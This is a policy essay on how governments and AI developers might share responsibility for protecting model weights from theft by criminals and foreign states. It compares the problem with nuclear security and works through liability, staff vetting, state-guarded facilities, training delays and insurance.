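When an alarm sounds at a nuclear plant, responders must stop the attackers before they succeed. Someone who copies model weights may never set off an alarm. Responders would often have enough time to intervene, since a thief limited to 10 megabits per second needs 18.5 days to copy a two-terabyte file, and a federal team could reach any data centre in the country within a day. But nobody will call the team unless someone notices the theft. If a developer has a one in ten chance of noticing before the copy is complete, even a perfect response team will prevent only one theft in ten.

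Nobody can retake the weights afterwards either. A developer that publishes a model's weights "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification", according to companies quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), and the same is true of a stolen model once the thief has passed it on. To reduce the harm, the developer could hurry to report the software flaws its model had found, because the thief's copy can find them too, and governments could make it harder for the thief to buy chips.

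The likely attackers also differ between nuclear sites and AI developers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) explains that nuclear security has traditionally aimed to keep non-state attackers away from dangerous material, and that an attacker would probably have to be physically present at the highest-risk sites. A foreign intelligence officer can attack an AI developer from an office in another country, with little risk of arrest.

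Lohn (2026), who studies AI and computer security at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that China's reasons to steal American models have grown. He gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the public cannot try, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. Lohn adds that China's incentives are mixed because its government fears depending on foreign technology that might contain hidden triggers.

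If a design basis threat (DBT) for model weights left out foreign states, the government would be responsible for more of the defence than the developer.

Much of that share is work done before a theft, such as discovering a planned operation or threatening sanctions. Deterrence has a mixed record here. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Lohn recalls hoping that China might keep to such a limit, but says he hears less optimism now.

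In both nuclear security and AI, other people can lose far more than the owner does. Anthropic recently found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could do this partly because the model runs on a system it controls. If someone stole a copy of the model, nobody would be monitoring its users.

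In both fields, the law also reserves some means of defence to the state. A power company may not own anti-aircraft missiles, and an AI developer may not tap foreign telephone lines or search intelligence files for a job applicant's name.

These similarities justify dividing the duty. But a government would have to do its part all year round, by vetting staff, looking for planned thefts and testing defences. Keeping a force ready for the day of an attack, as it might for a power plant, would not be enough. Someone would also have to check that the government did this work.

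### Five arrangements

The table shows five ways to divide the work, some of which a government could combine.

| Arrangement | Who decides how much protection is enough? | Who defends? | Who pays? | Who answers for a theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone, under liability | Developer, then the courts | Developer | Developer and its insurers | Developer |
| DBT with named state duties | Government | Developer up to a limit, government agencies above it | Each for its own share | Whichever failed in its duty |
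| Government staff and vetting inside companies | Government and developer | Both | Developer, taxpayers or both | Both, unless the law separates their tasks |
| State-owned or state-guarded facilities | Government | Government | Mainly taxpayers | The responsible minister |
| No training or release until security is good enough | Government | Developer | Developer, and customers who have to wait | Developer, and the official who gave permission |

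### Developers alone, under liability

Supporters of light regulation say companies already have strong reasons to protect their models, according to Arnold, who disagrees with them. Courts could punish carelessness afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, favours a similar approach to AI safety in general. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he would rather enforce existing laws when problems occur than regulate products before release.

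This approach has practical advantages. A developer's engineers know their own network better than any official, and they could change its defences without waiting for permission. Courts could use RAND's security levels as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The approach might be enough against criminals, whom well-understood measures can usually stop.

But a court can only award damages for harm that somebody discovers and traces to its source. Brundage points out that the public may never learn that a company was hacked, so national security could suffer while the company pays nothing. Suppose a theft would cost other people $100 billion, but they could trace the harm to the stolen model only one time in ten. The developer would then pay $10 billion per theft on average. A defence that cut the chance of theft by five percentage points would save other people $5 billion on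 average, but the developer only $500 million in damages. If the defence cost $2 billion, the developer might well not buy it.

Ladish thinks existing incentives might get companies to RAND's SL3, and some to SL4, but are very unlikely to get them to SL5 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). Courts could make up for the thefts nobody traces by awarding much higher damages for the thefts that are traced, but a single verdict might then bankrupt a developer.

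That possibility could change what companies want from the government. RedState's opinion article *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) suggests that the largest developers may be preparing for a new relationship with the state because full liability could destroy them. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of talking about government intervention to shift their legal liabilities. Neither article proves what the companies intend, but a company facing ruinous lawsuits would have a motive to seek government involvement. A government should therefore settle who is liable before it takes over any of the defence.

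### A DBT with named state duties

No government has written a DBT for AI developers, but several proposals contain parts of one. Lohn wants specific federal security requirements, limited to companies that can afford them. He suggests following California's SB 53, which uses a revenue threshold of $500 million. He thinks that if Congress will not pass a law, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may be able to issue binding directives, as another federal agency has done for pipelines and railways.

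*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies report their protections to the government, which could tighten the requirements as models become more capable. It predicts that companies will need help from intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls for the president to put one agency in charge of federal support for the industry. It also argues that officials should learn about models that developers keep for internal use, because Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about them than American leaders do.

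Under a design basis threat (DBT), officials rather than executives would decide which attackers a developer must defend against. That would be consistent with the view of Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), who argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that developers' security is "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision".

The danger is that the government would set the developer's duties but neglect its own, as has happened in nuclear security. Lohn describes CISA as short of staff after layoffs, with uncertain leadership, and interrupted by government shutdowns. Such an agency could order a developer to build better defences without being able to help it against a foreign state. The developer would then face inspections and fines, while the agency's failure might go unnoticed until after a theft.

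To prevent this, the government could issue a second document with every DBT. For each kind of attacker the DBT leaves out, the second document would name an agency, the work expected of it and a way to test whether it can do that work. The document would have to be secret, but a congressional committee could read it and question the agencies in private.

### Government staff and vetting inside companies

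Arnold would impose government security rules on the companies that build the most dangerous models and leave low-risk models unregulated. Staff would need federal vetting, clearance and continuous security training. The government would audit the data centres and treat the models, and the methods of building them, as state secrets. It would also share the cost. Alternatively, the government could charge the companies for its staff, as Britain and France charge nuclear operators for armed police.

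A recent arrest has increased interest in vetting. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. OpenAI dismissed him. The advocacy group Humans First has since warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information.

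Strict citizenship rules could do more damage than the spies they are meant to keep out. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and Brundage says that requiring clearances for everyone at a frontier company is not viable. Lohn warns that American policies that repelled foreign researchers have already helped China recruit them. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends attracting the best researchers from around the world as well as raising security requirements for developers.

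Those two aims are compatible if the rules apply to few people. For example, a developer might have 2,000 employees, of whom 800 are not American citizens. If only 40 employees can reach the weights directly, and the same share of them are not citizens, a citizenship rule for this group would affect 16 people, who could move to other work. A rule for the whole company would exclude all 800. Arnold's proposal to classify research methods would come closer to the company-wide rule, because most researchers need to know the methods.

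Vetting also creates records that foreign agencies can target. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, which held security clearance forms covering debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. A foreign agency that stole similar records on the 40 engineers would learn whom to approach and what to threaten them with.

If one of the 40 turned out to be a spy, the developer could blame the officials who approved him, and the officials could blame the developer for letting him copy the file. The law could prevent this by making the vetting agency responsible for its decisions and the developer responsible for what any one person can do without a colleague's approval.

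### State-owned and state-guarded facilities

Some people want the government to take over AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs" (Ackerman, 2026, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). He later clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he did not want the government to rescue the owners. His main concern is what the owners might do with AI, which is a separate problem from foreign spies.

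The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more government involvement but have not proposed nationalisation, as Il Foglio points out. Michael opposes both nationalisation and partial state ownership, such as the stake the Trump administration has taken in Intel. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, regards demands for central control as a familiar reaction to every major new technology (R Street Institute, 2026, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*).

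Security depends more on who runs the defences than on who owns the developer. A government could buy a 10% stake in a developer without vetting any of its engineers. It could instead build and guard a highly protected data centre and rent space in it to private developers, who would still own their models. The developers would then share the cost of a building that each might be unwilling to pay for alone.

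State control does not guarantee protection against theft. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. According to Ladish, China stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft, partly by hacking less secure companies that worked on it and using their access to reach others. A state-owned AI developer would also need suppliers, which attackers could exploit in the same way.

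Moving the best models into one building also makes that building a better target for sabotage or bombing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, as an unanswered research question, how to protect against open sabotage by a state, for instance by putting a data centre in a bunker. The American attack on Iran's underground plant at Fordow suggests that a bunker alone would not be enough.

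The most serious objection is that a president who controlled the most capable model could use it to watch opponents or influence an election, and no company could refuse. Private ownership can also concentrate power, and Michael himself warns against leaving too much of it to a few AI executives. But a government already has police and an army, so giving it the best AI models would concentrate power further. If the state only guarded the building, the developer could still decide who used the model and could take complaints to court. The guards would need a legal duty to obey court orders about access, because they would control the doors.

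### Waiting until security is good enough

A regulator approves a nuclear operator's security plan before any nuclear material enters the site. A similar rule for AI would have to apply before training, because the weights become worth stealing long before a company releases the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes stopping large training runs that don't meet set standards, such as notifying the government in advance.

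Lohn proposes a milder version. He thinks Congress should demand proof that developers can protect their technology before giving them the public help they want with electricity, water, finance and building permits. The government would not have to forbid anything, but a developer that needed no help could ignore the condition.

Delaying only the release could increase the danger. The model would be on fewer servers, which helps protect it, but a foreign state that could not buy access would have more reason to steal the weights. Lohn makes this point about Mythos. The Cipher Brief's article also describes unreleased models as the main risk to American interests.

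The usual objection to delaying training is that rivals would catch up. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and has a 50% chance of happening if training starts at once. The expected lead is then three months. If a two-month delay cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the developer keeps 80% of a four-month lead, or 3.2 months. After a three-month delay, the expected lead is only 2.4 months. A short delay can therefore pay for itself, while a longer one soon costs more than the theft it prevents. (The calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which would justify waiting longer.)

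The required level of security matters even more than the length of any one delay. The engineers drafting the SL5 standard hope to make SL5 security possible by 2028 or 2029, so a government that required it today would in effect stop frontier training for years, while requiring SL3 might delay careless companies by a few months.

### One developer and three grades of attacker

The 2,000-person developer can serve to test a DBT with named state duties. Officials follow the same procedure as for a nuclear DBT and set the limit at OC3 on RAND's scale. They then assign the work as follows:

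| Task | OC3: crime syndicate or disloyal employee | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building defences | Developer, at its own cost | Developer, with the government paying for the extra measures | Developer and government together, for very few models |
| Vetting staff | Developer | FBI, for the 40 people with direct access | FBI, with repeated checks |
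| Warning of attacks | Security firms hired by the developer | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA, with a dedicated team |
| Testing defences | Independent testers, who report to the regulator | Government team, every year | Government team, before training starts |
| Acting against the thieves | Police | FBI and the Treasury | The president, using any lawful means |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Regulator | A cabinet secretary | The president, who can postpone training |

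The developer builds the defences in the OC4 column because nobody else can safely change its network. The government pays for them and is responsible for whether they are good enough. Otherwise, officials could keep handing the developer more work, and the limit at OC3 would mean little.

An OC3 attack might begin when a gang pays an employee for a password. The developer's rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights should stop the gang. If the developer doesn't enforce the rule, the regulator can fine it or order it to take the weights offline.

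In an OC4 attack, a foreign agency threatens the family of one of the 40 engineers. The developer cannot find this out, but the NSA might. The second document therefore requires the NSA to alert a cleared security officer at the developer within 24 hours of learning of such a threat, unless a senior official decides in writing that the source is too valuable to risk. The security officer can then move several engineers to other work at once, so that the agency does not realise which engineer prompted the move. If the NSA says nothing and the weights are stolen, an inspector general can ask to see the written decision.

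The state's work can greatly reduce the risk to the weights without making them safe. Suppose foreign agencies mount five OC4 operations a year against this developer, each with a 20% chance of success against the developer's own defences. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 67%. If vetting, warnings and the extra defences cut each operation's chance to 6%, the yearly chance falls to 27%, which would still give a cabinet secretary who signed for that risk good reason to ask for more money.

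For OC5, the attacking agency might have tampered with the chips before the developer bought them, and neither the developer nor the government can yet promise to find such tampering. In the table, the president can therefore postpone training. If he lets it go ahead, he accepts the risk openly, which is better than letting the public assume that some agency has dealt with it.

Nobody can rely on these columns during an intrusion, because an engineer who sees data leaving cannot tell whether ten criminals or a thousand state employees are responsible. The developer should therefore disconnect the servers and report the intrusion in every case, and the government should respond until it knows more.

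*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a model for incident reporting, based partly on nuclear regulation. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would explain in writing why the system does not threaten national security. The developer would then have to tell a government agency within 24 hours about any event that weakened that argument, including near misses. The agency could help contain the damage, investigate the cause and order all the developers concerned to improve their defences. Ortega designed the regime for models already in public use, but a government could extend it to theft from a developer's internal network.

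After a theft, investigators would judge responsibility by the methods the thieves needed. If a foreign agency got in with a password that any criminal could have bought, they would hold the developer responsible, even though the thief was a state. If the theft required a recruited engineer or a secret software flaw, they would look at what the FBI and the NSA had done. Neither the developer nor the agencies should make this judgement, because the developer would benefit from calling the attack sophisticated and the agencies from calling it simple.

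### Who bears the losses

Nuclear law treats the duty to pay victims separately from the duty to defend the site. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, an operator must compensate people for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong. But it is exempt if the damage results directly from "an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection". The American nuclear compensation scheme also excludes claims arising from an act of war.

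The nuclear liability conventions do not list terrorism among the exemptions from operator liability. If thirty terrorists attack a plant whose design basis threat (DBT) describes six, the state has the main responsibility for stopping them, but the operator may still have to compensate neighbours for the damage.

After an act of war, victims may have nobody obliged to compensate them, because the exemption releases the operator without requiring its government to pay instead. They can ask the attacking country for money, which it will probably refuse, or hope that their own government helps them. German law closes part of this gap by keeping the operator liable for damage caused by war, up to the €2.5 billion that the state guarantees.

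The conventions' exemption for armed conflict would seldom help an AI developer, because spying in peacetime is not armed conflict. A government that wanted to release developers from liability for theft by foreign states would have to write a new rule. Basing that rule on whether the thief worked for a foreign state would be a mistake, because it would excuse even a developer that protected its weights with only a weak password.

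Insurers have already had to decide how to treat attacks by states. In 2017, malware called NotPetya spread around the world and damaged thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. The American government later attributed the attack to the Russian military. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for war. New Jersey courts ruled against the insurers, and the parties settled in 2024.

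Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required specialised cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Each policy must also set out how the insurer and customer will decide whether a state was behind an attack.

A quiet theft of weights would not stop a country from functioning, so the exclusion might not apply, although an insurer could argue that the theft had weakened the country's security. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the developer might still recover little, because cyber policies commonly do not cover the lost value of trade secrets. If a policy excludes state-backed theft more broadly, a developer that helps the FBI identify a foreign agency as the thief may lose its insurance payment, which gives it a reason not to help.

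A government could divide liability for losses according to the duties in the table. The developer would be liable for any theft that OC3 methods could have achieved. If a theft needed stronger methods, the developer would pay the first $1 billion of other people's losses, so that it still had a reason to be careful, and the government would pay the rest. If a model stolen with those stronger methods caused others $10 billion in losses, taxpayers would owe $9 billion.

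Taxpayers could reasonably object to insuring some of the richest companies in the world. Charging developers an annual fee for the guarantee would answer part of that objection, and charging more for weak defences would give developers a reason to improve them. It would still be hard to trace the harm to the stolen model, as it is under ordinary liability. But the finance ministry could lose money if the state's defence failed, so it would have a reason to check each year whether the FBI had vetted the 40 engineers.
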